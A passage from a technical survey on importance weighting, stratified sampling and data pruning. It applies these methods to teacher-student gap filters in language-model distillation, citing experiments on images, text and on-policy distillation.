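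They also point out that reweighting cannot restore the detail lost when an area has few examples. Four prompts about admitting mistakes can be weighted to count as much as eighty, but they still cover only four situations. If all four are about coding errors, the student learns nothing about admitting a mistake in medical advice.

### Drawing a fixed number from a pool

A developer with a fixed budget may prefer to draw exactly M prompts from a pool of N, one after another, without putting any back. The probabilities then change after each draw, and simple importance weights no longer give an unbiased estimate. Farquhar and colleagues derived two estimates that are unbiased. Let qₘ be the probability, given the earlier draws, of drawing the prompt that came up at draw m, and let ℓₘ be its loss. The plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE, is

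PURE = (1/M) Σ [ 1/(N qₘ) + (M − m)/N ] ℓₘ.

The first term in the brackets is the importance weight. The second corrects for later draws excluding prompts that have already been drawn.

PURE has an odd side effect. If a developer draws two prompts from a pool of four, with equal chances throughout, the first gets a weight of 1.25 and the second 0.75, although nothing distinguishes them except their order. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this effect:

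LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘ ℓₘ, where vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [ 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 ].

With equal chances, both prompts now get a weight of 1. If one of the four had a 70% chance of being drawn first and the others 10% each, the first prompt drawn would get a weight of 0.57 if it was the favoured one and 2 if it was any of the others. LURE also varies less than PURE from one sample to another, under a mild assumption about how the draws are made.

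Drawing prompts with unequal probabilities can make the estimate more precise and reduce the computation it needs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if each draw picks prompts with probabilities proportional to their losses, both estimates equal the pool's average loss exactly, however few prompts the developer draws. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing every loss in advance, but it explains why a rule that favours high-loss prompts can beat random sampling once the weights are applied.

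Both estimates require every remaining prompt to have some chance of being picked at each draw. A rule that always takes the top-scoring prompt gives the others no chance, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest either picking uniformly at random a small fraction of the time or turning the scores into probabilities and sampling from those.

### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups and samples each at its own rate, so that a small group's representation doesn't depend on chance. Each sampled prompt gets a weight equal to its group's size divided by the number sampled from that group.

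In the invented pool, the developer could return all 80 dropped prompts about admitting mistakes at a weight of 1, and fill the other 335 places with refusal and flattery prompts at a weight of about 24.5. The total is still 2,115 prompts. The overall effective sample size falls from 596 to about 491, but the student trains on all 100 prompts about admitting mistakes. That seems worthwhile if the behaviour matters more than its 1% share of the pool implies.

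Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023) tested a mixture of this kind in *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*. They wanted an accurate overall classifier whose rate of correctly identifying positive cases differed by no more than 0.1 between two groups of people. Half of their sampling went to examples on which several candidate classifiers disagreed, and half was split equally between the two groups, with importance weights to correct for both. On artificial data in which one group was much larger, the difference was 0.095 with the balanced half and 0.123 without it, the same as with ordinary random sampling. The standard errors were 0.009 and 0.016, so the improvement could be partly chance, but it suggests that sampling for accuracy can miss a second goal unless some of the samples are chosen for that goal.

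A developer can define the groups by sorting prompts by behaviour, but only for values they have thought of. Dasgupta and Hsu, whose four-group example showed how a learner can miss a group, proposed letting an algorithm find the groups. It clusters similar examples, requests labels for random examples in each cluster, and splits any cluster whose labels are mixed. Clustering the prompts might reveal forty questions from distressed users in the pool, which nobody had counted as a category. However, two prompts with similar wording can call for different values.

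### When correction helps training

Farquhar and colleagues trained models on the same selected examples with and without the weights, and found that correction helps simple models but can hurt neural networks.

Their first experiment fitted a straight line to curved data. The pool held 101 points, five of them in a small, distant cluster, and the selection rule favoured points far from those already chosen. Without weights, the unusual points pulled the line away from the rest. With PURE or LURE, the line was close to the one the whole pool would have given, even with few points. The result held over 1,000 repetitions.

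The second used a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random labels and made zeros a hundred times as common as nines. Training started with ten random images and added more one at a time, favouring those expected to be most informative. The weights removed the bias from the loss estimate, as the theory predicts, but the networks trained with them did slightly worse on new images than those trained without.

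Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Choosing difficult examples makes the training loss too high, and the two errors partly cancel. Removing only one of them leaves nothing to offset the other. A straight line hardly overfits 101 points, so it has little of the second bias to offset the first. The scores cover the whole test set, so they don't show how the networks did on the rare nines, which are the closest thing in the experiment to a rarely prompted value.

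Weights can also lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starting points.

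The likely reason is that a network able to classify every training example correctly doesn't have to get one wrong to get another right. Further training only makes it more confident. For simple linear networks, earlier theory showed that the boundary between the classes then settles where the margin on both sides is widest, a position that depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory to deep networks. A student project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), repeated several of the experiments and also found that the effect of the weights fades.

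Byrd and Lipton also saw importance weights lose their effect on text, when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, but the size of the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, so it is hard to know how much difference a weight of 20 makes. Fine-tuning today often makes only a few passes through the data, so it may stop while the weights still matter. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that, in theory too, the weights can still matter after a finite number of steps.

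### Letting dropped examples return

A sample that changes during training relies less on heavy weights. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *InfoBatch*, tested a method that works as follows:

1. Before each pass through the data, find the examples whose latest loss is below the average.
2. Drop each of these with probability r, usually one half.
3. Multiply the gradients of the low-loss examples that remain by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is one half.
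4. For roughly the last eighth of training, use all the data.

A network trained on all of a 100-category image set reached 78.2% accuracy. With half the computation, it reached 72.1% on one fixed random half of the images, 75.3% on a new random half in each pass, and 78.1% with InfoBatch. Letting dropped examples return therefore accounts for a good part of InfoBatch's gain over the fixed half. In a separate comparison, rescaling the gradients added 0.4 to 0.6 points.

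The choice of which examples to drop made little difference. With the rescaling and the final passes on all the data, Qin and colleagues got 80.6% accuracy from a larger network when they dropped low-loss examples and 80.5% when they dropped examples at random. Accuracy fell when r rose above about 0.6, and the 5% sample from the invented pool corresponds to an r of 0.95.

A gap filter could also redraw its sample on each pass. Drawing a new 5% of the dropped prompts for each of three passes would show the student about 11 different dropped prompts about admitting mistakes instead of 4. Redrawing can't help when training makes only one pass, which Qin and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

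The InfoBatch paper also includes one small test on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on a set of instructions that another method had already cut to 2% of its size. InfoBatch shortened training from 18.0 to 14.4 minutes and left the average of four benchmark scores unchanged at 26.3. The coding score rose by 3.1 points, while scores on two reasoning and knowledge tests fell by 1.9 and 1.3. None of the four benchmarks measured refusals or honesty.

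The clearest evidence from language models concerns tokens. Storing a teacher's probability for every possible next token takes an enormous amount of space, so developers often keep only the most likely ones and treat the rest as zero, which is a hard threshold within a single prediction. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, compared this with drawing tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, using importance weighting to keep the estimate unbiased. They trained students of 300 million parameters from scratch with a teacher of 3 billion:

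| What the student learned from | Loss | Calibration error | Angle from the full gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone, no teacher | 2.81 | 0.4–1.2% | – |
| Teacher's 12 likeliest tokens | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| About 12 randomly drawn tokens | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
| All of the teacher's probabilities | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

The student trained on only the teacher's most likely tokens was overconfident and did worse than a student trained without a teacher. The student trained on randomly sampled tokens did as well as one trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities. The pattern was the same for a 3-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. However, when Anshumann and colleagues sampled tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the estimates were still unbiased but so noisy that training failed.

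This supports random sampling over a hard cut-off in distillation, at least for predicting text. It's weaker evidence for sampling prompts. The noise could average out over the student's billions of predictions, each with its own random draw, but it can't over four prompts about admitting mistakes, however they are weighted.

Weights are safer for measuring a student than for training it, because a finished model can't overfit the examples that test it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the LURE estimator for this purpose. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used it to estimate the loss of models with up to 70 billion parameters from a limited number of labelled examples, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) builds on it. If the developer kept part of the random sample of dropped prompts out of training, that part could also be used to test the student.

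## Data pruning: training on hard, easy or random subsets

Data pruning means removing part of a training set and training on the rest. A developer usually trains a preliminary model on all the data, uses it to score the difficulty of each example, drops either the easiest or the hardest examples, and trains a new model on what remains. Most methods choose the subset once, whereas InfoBatch lets dropped examples return. A gap filter is a kind of data pruning in which the score compares two models. Research on simpler scores shows how much data a developer can remove before accuracy falls, and on which examples it falls first. Almost all of this research measures how accurately models classify images, so it applies to values only by analogy.

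### Measuring difficulty

One score counts how often a network forgets an example during training. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) recorded a forgetting event whenever a network misclassified an image it had classified correctly the last time it came up. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Across five training runs, the networks never forgot 31% of the images once they had learned them. These were mostly obvious cases, such as a plane against a clear sky. When Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the images random labels, the networks forgot those images most often, so a high count can also mean the label is wrong.

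Forgetting counts require a long training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score that a developer can calculate after a few passes through the data:

EL2N(x, y) = average of ‖p(x) − y‖.

Here p(x) lists the probabilities that the network gives to each class, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The average is over several networks with different random starting points. With three classes, a network that gives the correct class 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1 has an error of √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.37. If it gives the correct class 0.1 and the others 0.8 and 0.1, the error is about 1.21.

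The margin is simpler still:

m = z(correct class) − largest z(any other class),

where z is the network's raw output for a class before it becomes a probability. A large margin means an easy example, a margin near zero means that the example lies close to the boundary between two classes, and a negative margin means that the network is wrong.

Paul and colleagues removed the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores, and accuracy rose slightly. On CIFAR-100, removing a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

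The gap filter drops prompts that both models answer badly, whereas EL2N would rate them as hard, so a developer who keeps hard examples would keep them. But EL2N needs a known correct answer, which questions about values often lack.

### Hard examples when data are plentiful, easy ones when scarce

The best theory of which examples to keep comes from Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. It concerns the perceptron, a very simple model that multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. A teacher perceptron with weights T labels random inputs, so that y = sign(T·x), and its labels are correct by definition. The pruning then works as follows:

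1. Train a probe perceptron briefly on all the examples, which gives it weights J.
2. Calculate each example's margin, m = y(J·x).
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new perceptron on those until it fits them.

Whether to keep hard or easy examples depends on how many examples there are for each weight. Keeping the hard ones gives a much lower error than keeping the same number at random if there are many examples per weight. If there are few, hard examples are worse than random ones, and easy examples are better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies. Hard ones fix its exact position, which is of little use to a learner that doesn't yet have the rough position. With random examples, the error falls in proportion to one over their number. Sorscher and colleagues showed that it can fall exponentially if the developer keeps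 a smaller fraction of the examples as the starting pool grows.

That requires an accurate score. If the probe's weights lie at an angle to the teacher's, the examples closest to the probe's boundary may be far from the true one. At an angle of 10°, the probe mislabels about 5.6% of the inputs (10/180), and keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20°, it mislabels about 11%, and the limit rises to 46%. Even a fairly accurate probe is therefore not accurate enough for aggressive pruning. The judge's errors should limit a gap filter in a similar way, although these figures hold only for perceptrons with random inputs.

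Sorscher and colleagues then trained image networks and found the same switch from easy to hard examples on CIFAR-10 as the pool grew. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, the best scores allowed them to drop about 20% of the data with almost no loss, but most of the scores that had worked on small datasets did not. They also fine-tuned a network already trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and it did at least as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. This experiment is their closest to fine-tuning a language model, and it suggests that a capable student needs few examples to learn something new. However, they measured performance only on the new task, so the result doesn't show how much of its earlier ability the network kept.

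### When most of the data goes

The gap filter in the invented pool dropped 83% of the prompts. At rates like that, difficulty scores fail badly on images. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, compared several scores with random selection on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on all the data reaches 95.2% accuracy:

| What the developer keeps | 30% removed | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
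| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random images | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Most often forgotten | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Highest EL2N | 95.4 | 94.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| Smallest margins over training | 95.1 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method, using forgetting counts | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

All three scores beat random selection when up to 50% of the training data is pruned. When 90% is pruned, the network trained on the examples with the highest EL2N scores is right about 22% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

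Paul and colleagues had suspected that extreme pruning removes whole groups of images that are common in the test set. Zheng and colleagues measured this as the average distance from a test image to the nearest image kept, in a trained network's internal representation. Forgetting counts and random selection gave about the same distance with 30% of the images removed, but with 90% removed it was 0.631 for forgetting counts and 0.589 for random selection. Easy images tend to cluster in the most crowded regions, so a rule that drops them first eventually empties those regions.

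Their own method spreads the selection across all levels of difficulty:

1. Remove the very hardest images, many of which have wrong labels. The best share to remove was 30% of the dataset when pruning CIFAR-10 by 90%.
2. Divide the range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
3. Give each band an equal share of the places, and pass on any that a small band can't fill.
4. Fill each band's places at random.

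Both parts of the method matter. At 90% pruning, spreading the selection without first removing the hardest images gave 59.4% accuracy, and removing the hardest images without spreading the selection gave 80.6%. Zheng and colleagues also sampled images with a probability that rose with difficulty. This reached 77.7%, slightly below uniform random selection, so giving every image some chance of selection isn't enough to beat it. *SubZeroCore* (2025) also selects for coverage, but without training a model to score the images.

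With 90% of ImageNet's training images removed, EL2N gave 13.0% accuracy, while random selection and forgetting counts both gave 52.3%. The forgetting counts came from only 90 passes through over a million images, so many images had the same count. The procedure broke those ties at random, which probably kept its accuracy from dropping as far as EL2N's. A judge that scores in whole points also leaves many prompts tied, but a gap filter with a fixed threshold drops all the tied prompts below it instead of sampling from them.

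Rescoring examples during pruning also helps. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, removed easy images in steps of 10%, rescoring the rest after each step. This kept some easy images in the set and worked better than removing them all at once. With 30% of ImageNet removed, accuracy was about 1.1 points higher than with random selection, a gain they estimated to be equivalent to adding 100,000 images. They suggest that if most of the dogs in a dataset are white, white dogs are easy and black dogs are hard. Removing too many white dogs then produces a network that fails on most of the dogs in the test set.

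More data doesn't solve this problem. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) proved that as the pool of data grows without limit, a rule that keeps the top-scoring fraction ends up keeping only examples from one fixed region. The model can then behave in any way outside that region without raising its training loss. Under mild conditions, any such rule does worse than random selection on some data distribution once the fraction it keeps is small enough, which they suggest is roughly 30% in practice. Their strongest results assume very large models, but they saw the same drop on ordinary image networks.

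The damage is worse when the score depends on the label. In one of their simulations, an input usually has one label but occasionally has the other, and the score favours examples on which a good model makes a large error. When they kept only 20% of the data, most of the remaining examples had the rarer label, which reversed the usual pattern. This is an extreme form of what happened in the example of the user asking whether to leave a job, where the filter kept the teacher's rarer answer and dropped its usual one.

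To address this, Ayed and Hayou filled 10% of the selected subset with randomly chosen examples that the pruning method had rejected, and used importance weights to correct for the selection. In the simulation, this removed the lasting error, and at moderate pruning rates the learner needed only a half to a third as much data as with random selection. When they kept only 10% of the data, random selection still performed better.

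### Who loses when the average holds

Average accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. In *DRoP* (2024), Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe compared pruning methods class by class. One method, which favours images whose predictions vary most during training, had arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one type of network, but when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to drop the classes that were already hardest, and its average stayed high because the network did well on the others. Sorscher and colleagues had also found that every pruning score they tried on ImageNet made the classes less balanced, and they had to add a balancing rule to maintain accuracy.

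DRoP decides how much of each class to keep from the errors of a preliminary model. If that model classifies a share rₖ of class k correctly, and the developer wants to keep a fraction d of the whole dataset, the fraction of class k to keep is

dₖ = d(1 − rₖ) / Z, where Z = Σ (1 − rₖ) Nₖ / N,

Nₖ is the size of the class and N is the size of the dataset. Suppose two classes of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the developer wants to keep half the data. Z is then 0.25, and DRoP keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. If a quota exceeds 100%, the developer keeps the whole class and shares the excess among the other classes. DRoP selects examples at random within each class.

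Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised accuracy on the worst class to 45.4%, from 35.8% when training on all the data, but lowered average accuracy by just under six points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful failures in the worst class are, and for values they could be very harmful.

The random choice within classes is important. Vysogorets and colleagues illustrate this with two classes spread along a line, one tightly and one widely. The boundary with the lowest average error gets 4.8% of the tight class and 12.1% of the wide class wrong, while a boundary closer to the tight class would get 9.1% of each wrong. Dropping the most typical examples removes more of the tight class but barely moves the boundary. Dropping the same numbers from each class at random moves the boundary and helps the wide class. In their image experiments too, random selection often did better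 on the worst classes than the scoring method whose class proportions it copied.

Suppose the developer keeps 17% of the invented pool and applies DRoP's formula, using the share of prompts on which the student does worse as the error rate for each behaviour. The quotas for refusal, flattery and admitting mistakes then exactly match the numbers that the gap filter kept. The student did worse on all 120 of the filter's refusal prompts, whereas DRoP's 120 would include about 118 on which it did no worse. Many of those 118 could serve as anchor data. However, only about 624 of DRoP's 1,560 flattery prompts would show the student something its teacher does better.

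Quotas need a developer who knows the classes and checks them, and the choice of score can decide whether a class survives at all. Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, fine-tuned BERT to recognise sexist posts, which made up about 20% of 23,541 training texts. They pruned the texts by EL2N and by pointwise V-information, or PVI, which measures how much reading a text helps a model predict its label:

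PVI = log₂ p(label given the text) − log₂ p(label given no text).

Pruning the easiest 20% of texts by PVI removed almost all the sexist posts. Pruning the easiest texts by EL2N did not make the imbalance worse, but pruning more than 25% of the hardest texts by EL2N removed most of the sexist posts.

The PVI formula probably explains its result. Without seeing the text, a model that has learned the class proportions gives "sexist" a probability of 0.2 and "not sexist" 0.8. A sexist post that the model labels correctly with full confidence therefore scores about 2.3 bits, and a non-sexist one only 0.3. So the texts that PVI ranks as easiest are mainly the sexist posts that the model recognises well, which are the ones a developer would most want to keep.

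Randomly removing up to half of the texts did not significantly change performance. The task was to detect sexism in other people's writing, so it didn't test a model's own conduct, but it shows that a developer can't tell from the word "easy" which group a pruning rule will remove.

### Recent theory and language models

Sorscher and colleagues assumed correct labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the theory to a generator that labels the data, possibly badly, and a separate pruner that ranks the examples. Keeping the hard examples is best when both are excellent and data are plentiful, but keeping the easy ones is best when the generator is poor and the pruner excellent, presumably because a poor generator makes most of its mistakes near the decision boundary, where the hard examples lie. In a gap filter, the teacher is the generator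 and the judge is part of the pruner. If the teacher is unreliable on difficult moral questions, that would be a reason to keep more easy prompts.

In this theory, too, training on all the data is usually better than pruning. In simulations of four combinations of generator quality and pool size, using all the data gave the lowest error in three. Keeping a few hard examples was best only with a strong generator and a large pool. On ImageNet, easy examples were better when the generator had trained on 160,000 images, and hard ones when it had trained on 1.2 million.

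Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results from language models trained on mathematics. On a competition test called AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of the problems after training on 1,000 selected examples, and 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000. On the hardest questions, though, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the model already being strong on most of the test but weak on the hardest part. The theory fits these results only loosely, because the scores come from separate studies with different data, and a stronger model had written many of the solutions. Even without the theory, a training set that is large enough for good average performance can be far too small for the hardest cases.

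Comparisons on other language tasks also give reason for caution about difficulty scores. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five of them for fine-tuning language models and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Most methods, including random selection, stopped improving by the time they used half the data. The best method generally depended on the dataset and not on the model, and one score was consistently best on two sets of common-sense questions. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) found that selecting difficult examples works well when the developer can keep a lot of data. When the test differed substantially from the training data, selecting examples similar to the test worked better. This second finding may matter more for values, because an aligned model in use faces many requests unlike those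 in its training pool.

### Starting with the behaviour

At mild pruning rates, then, the easy examples were mostly redundant. But in most of these experiments the final model started from random weights, so the danger was that it would fail to learn something. For an aligned student, the danger is losing behaviour it already has.

Toneva and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to this. They took 5,000 images that networks never forgot and 5,000 that they forgot at least once, and trained a network on the two sets in turn, for 20 passes each. Training on the forgettable images only slightly reduced accuracy on the never-forgotten ones, while training on the never-forgotten images reduced accuracy on the forgettable ones much more. Training on hard examples seemed to preserve accuracy on easy ones, which is encouraging for a filter that keeps hard prompts.

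But both sets came from the same ten classes, so a network learning to recognise an unusual plane was still learning about planes. The 120 refusal prompts in the invented pool might support the student's easier refusals in the same way. But if the student never did worse than its teacher on a behaviour, there would be no kept prompts to support that behaviour.

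## Selecting by teacher-student gap in language-model training

Most pruning research scores examples with a single model, usually an image classifier. Since 2023, researchers have also trained language models on data chosen by comparing a student with a teacher. They report chat quality or accuracy on mathematics, coding, search and similar tasks, but not refusals, honesty or flattery. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about values. They show how reliably a gap indicates something the student needs to learn, and how much the student can still learn from prompts without a gap.

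### Half hard, half easy

Jiang and colleagues built Lion by training LLaMA, an open language model, to imitate ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the teacher, the judge and the author of new prompts. Starting from 52,000 prompts, they ran three rounds of the following steps:

1. Train the student on ChatGPT's answers to the current training prompts.
2. Have ChatGPT score both models' answers to every prompt collected so far, on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Score each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the results.
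3. Call a prompt hard if ChatGPT's answer leads by at least one point, and easy otherwise.
4. Have ChatGPT write 6,000 new prompts, half modelled on hard prompts and half on easy ones, and use these as the next training prompts.

The hard prompts leaned towards mathematics and coding. Jiang and colleagues added the easy half to make the prompts more varied and to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. So this early gap filter was already used with something like anchor data, although the easy prompts were new, not ones the filter had set aside.

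They also varied the mix for a student with 7 billion parameters:

| Hard to easy prompts | Chat quality, as % of ChatGPT's | Exam questions correct | Reasoning tasks correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hard | 89.6 | 24.3% | 30.8% |
| 2:1 | 93.0 | 25.7% | 33.1% |
| 1:1 | 93.8 | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| 1:2 | 91.8 | 23.9% | 29.6% |
| All easy | 90.0 | 22.1% | 24.3% |

Training on hard prompts alone lowered chat quality by about four points compared with the even mix. That supports keeping some easy prompts, but it doesn't show that forgetting caused the loss, because the all-hard set was also less varied. Variety also seems to matter when choosing the threshold. Chat quality rose from 89.6 with a threshold of zero to 94.1 with a threshold of 1.5, then fell to 92.2 with a threshold of 2. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to less diverse hard prompts.

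Lion's developers expected it to avoid undesirable behaviour by imitating ChatGPT. But the judge's four criteria didn't include harm, so a prompt could have counted as easy even if the student's answer was as helpful as ChatGPT's but considerably less careful.

### Three filters in a row

Bian and colleagues had an unusual reason for filtering, which is that their teachers were worse than the student overall. When they trained agents by reinforcement learning, the agents forgot how to solve some problems as they learned to solve others. In one run, the final version of the model solved 2,808 validation tasks, while 4,553 tasks had been solved by at least three of the versions saved along the way. Agentic-OPD takes the best version as the student and uses all the saved versions as possible teachers. It regularly switches to the teacher that solves the most problems the student currently fails,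 giving extra weight to problems that have stayed unsolved. Three filters then decide what the student trains on:

1. The problem filter has the student and teacher attempt each problem several times, and keeps it only if the teacher succeeds more often.
2. The rollout filter keeps only the student's failed attempts at those problems.
3. The turn filter limits training to the text that the student wrote in those attempts, such as its reasoning, commands and answers. It leaves out search results and other text that came from the environment.

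Bian and colleagues argue that, without filters, training on a teacher that is better on only some problems would overwrite what the student already does well. Here the gap filter protects existing behaviour from the teacher's worse answers, but not from the side effects of training on other prompts.

The filters accounted for most of the improvement in a test with a 3-billion-parameter student that answered questions by searching Wikipedia:

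| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student before distillation | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| Agentic-OPD | 45.4% | 37.9% |
| With teachers chosen at random | 43.6% | 36.1% |
| Without the three filters | 42.7% | 35.3% |

Bian and colleagues removed all three filters together, so the test doesn't show how much the problem filter contributed. The gain might come mostly from skipping the student's successful attempts.

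The Agentic-OPD comparison does avoid one weakness of the mathematics experiment by Chen and colleagues, where filtering also shortened training. Agentic-OPD keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch, up to a limit. If a quarter of the student's attempts pass the filters, each update needs four times as many attempts from both models as it would without filtering.

The filters also didn't prevent forgetting. On 2,000 validation questions, a 4-billion-parameter student regained 60 that earlier versions had solved but lost 45 that it could solve before distillation.

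### Choosing tokens within an answer

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token, so a developer can also train on only some of the tokens in an answer. The tokens on which teacher and student disagree most seem like the obvious choice.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much a student improves, without training, when some of its tokens are replaced with its teacher's. A student with 1.7 billion parameters wrote solutions to mathematics problems. It and its 4-billion-parameter teacher preferred different next tokens at about 14% of positions. At some of these positions, the researchers substituted the teacher's token and let the student continue. Alone, the student solved 28.4% of the problems. With about 408 replacements per solution, covering roughly 90% of the disagreements, it solved 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%.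 With only about 25 replacements, choosing the positions with the highest KL divergence gave an accuracy 18 percentage points higher than choosing disagreements at random.

Training a student on the tokens where it disagrees most with its teacher has worked less well than training it on a random selection. In *Streaming On-Policy Distillation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 0.6-billion-parameter student and tested the student on school mathematics. Each version of the student trained on about half of the available tokens. Accuracy was 69.45% when they kept the tokens with the most disagreement, 71.80% when they kept a random half, and 72.55% when they ranked tokens by disagreement multiplied by the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens.

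Each figure comes from a single training run, and Zhu and Wang picked the best of three checkpoints using the test questions. With 1,319 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between 71.80% and 72.55% means little. The poor result for high disagreement is more convincing, because its accuracy was below that of random selection at all three checkpoints, averaging 66.74% compared with 71.55% for random selection.

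A token can be valuable when someone inserts it and still be hard for the student to learn. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, divide disagreement according to whether the student already considers the teacher's choices plausible. Let D be the KL divergence between the two models over their likeliest tokens, and let C be the share of the teacher's probability that falls on the student's likeliest tokens, usually the top 16. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1,

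learnable disagreement = D × C,

incompatible disagreement = D × (1 − C).

If D is 0.8 and C is 0.9, the learnable part is 0.72. If C is 0.2 instead, the learnable part falls to 0.16, although the models disagree just as much.

To test this, Wang and colleagues held fixed a set of passages the student had written and measured how much closer training brought the student's predictions to the teacher's at each position. Learnable disagreement predicted the improvement about twice as strongly as incompatible disagreement (regression coefficients of about 0.087 and 0.044). They then trained students on the 10% of tokens with the most learnable disagreement. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 44.9% on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding, science and instruction following, compared with 42.4% after training on every token. For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher,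 both methods averaged about 54.6%.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Replacing a single token helped more than usual when the teacher's preferred token was outside the student's top 16, but training resolved only 14.6% of those disagreements, compared with 37.0% of the others. The rate was lower partly because training compared the models only on the student's top 16 tokens, so it never directly raised the probability of any other token.

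This could keep a student from learning some of its teacher's values. Suppose a teacher would begin an answer by admitting a mistake, but the student gives that opening almost no probability. A gap filter would keep the prompt because the teacher's answer is better, but on-policy distillation restricted to learnable tokens might then skip the token that starts the admission. Supervised fine-tuning would at least show the student the teacher's opening.

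Disagreement between teacher and student is not a substitute for the judge. In the *DiffGate* comparison, it did not help identify wrong mathematics answers and did only slightly better on code, scoring 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At most, a large disagreement may help a developer find useful tokens in an answer that a judge has already marked as bad.

Training can also create disagreements on tokens where the student and teacher already agreed. Li and colleagues found that one ordinary distillation run with no filter resolved 35.5% of the original disagreements but added new ones equal to 12.9% of the original number, or about 2% of the tokens on which the models had agreed. Early in training, correcting the new disagreements raised accuracy less than correcting random ones, so many of them may have been harmless for mathematics.

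### Prompts that neither model can solve

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, found that a student can learn a lot from prompts that a gap filter would drop, whether because both models succeed or because both fail. They had a student and teacher of 1.5 billion parameters each attempt 1,000 mathematics problems 16 times. They called a problem hard if the two models' average success rate was below 10% and easy if it was above 90%. In both groups, the gap between the models must be less than 20 percentage points, so a filter with that threshold would drop every problem. Hou and colleagues then distilled the teacher into the student using only eight problems at a time:

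| Training problems | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% |
| 8 easy | 51.2% |
| 8 random | 52.1% |
| 8 hard | 53.6% |
| All 17,000 | 53.7% |

The teacher scored 55.9%. Training on eight hard problems worked as well as training on the full set, but even eight easy ones gave 8.8 of the 11.3 points the full set added. The student's accuracy on new problems kept rising after it was solving the easy training problems every time, and while it was still failing the hard ones every time.

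On-policy distillation can work this way because it never checks the final answer. The student learns how the teacher would continue at each step. After training on a single problem, it had moved closest to the teacher on words such as "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Because". Hard problems seem to have helped mainly because their solutions were longer. When Hou and colleagues cut off all solutions at 1,024 tokens, the advantage of training on one hard problem rather than one easy problem shrank from 3.9 points to 0.5.

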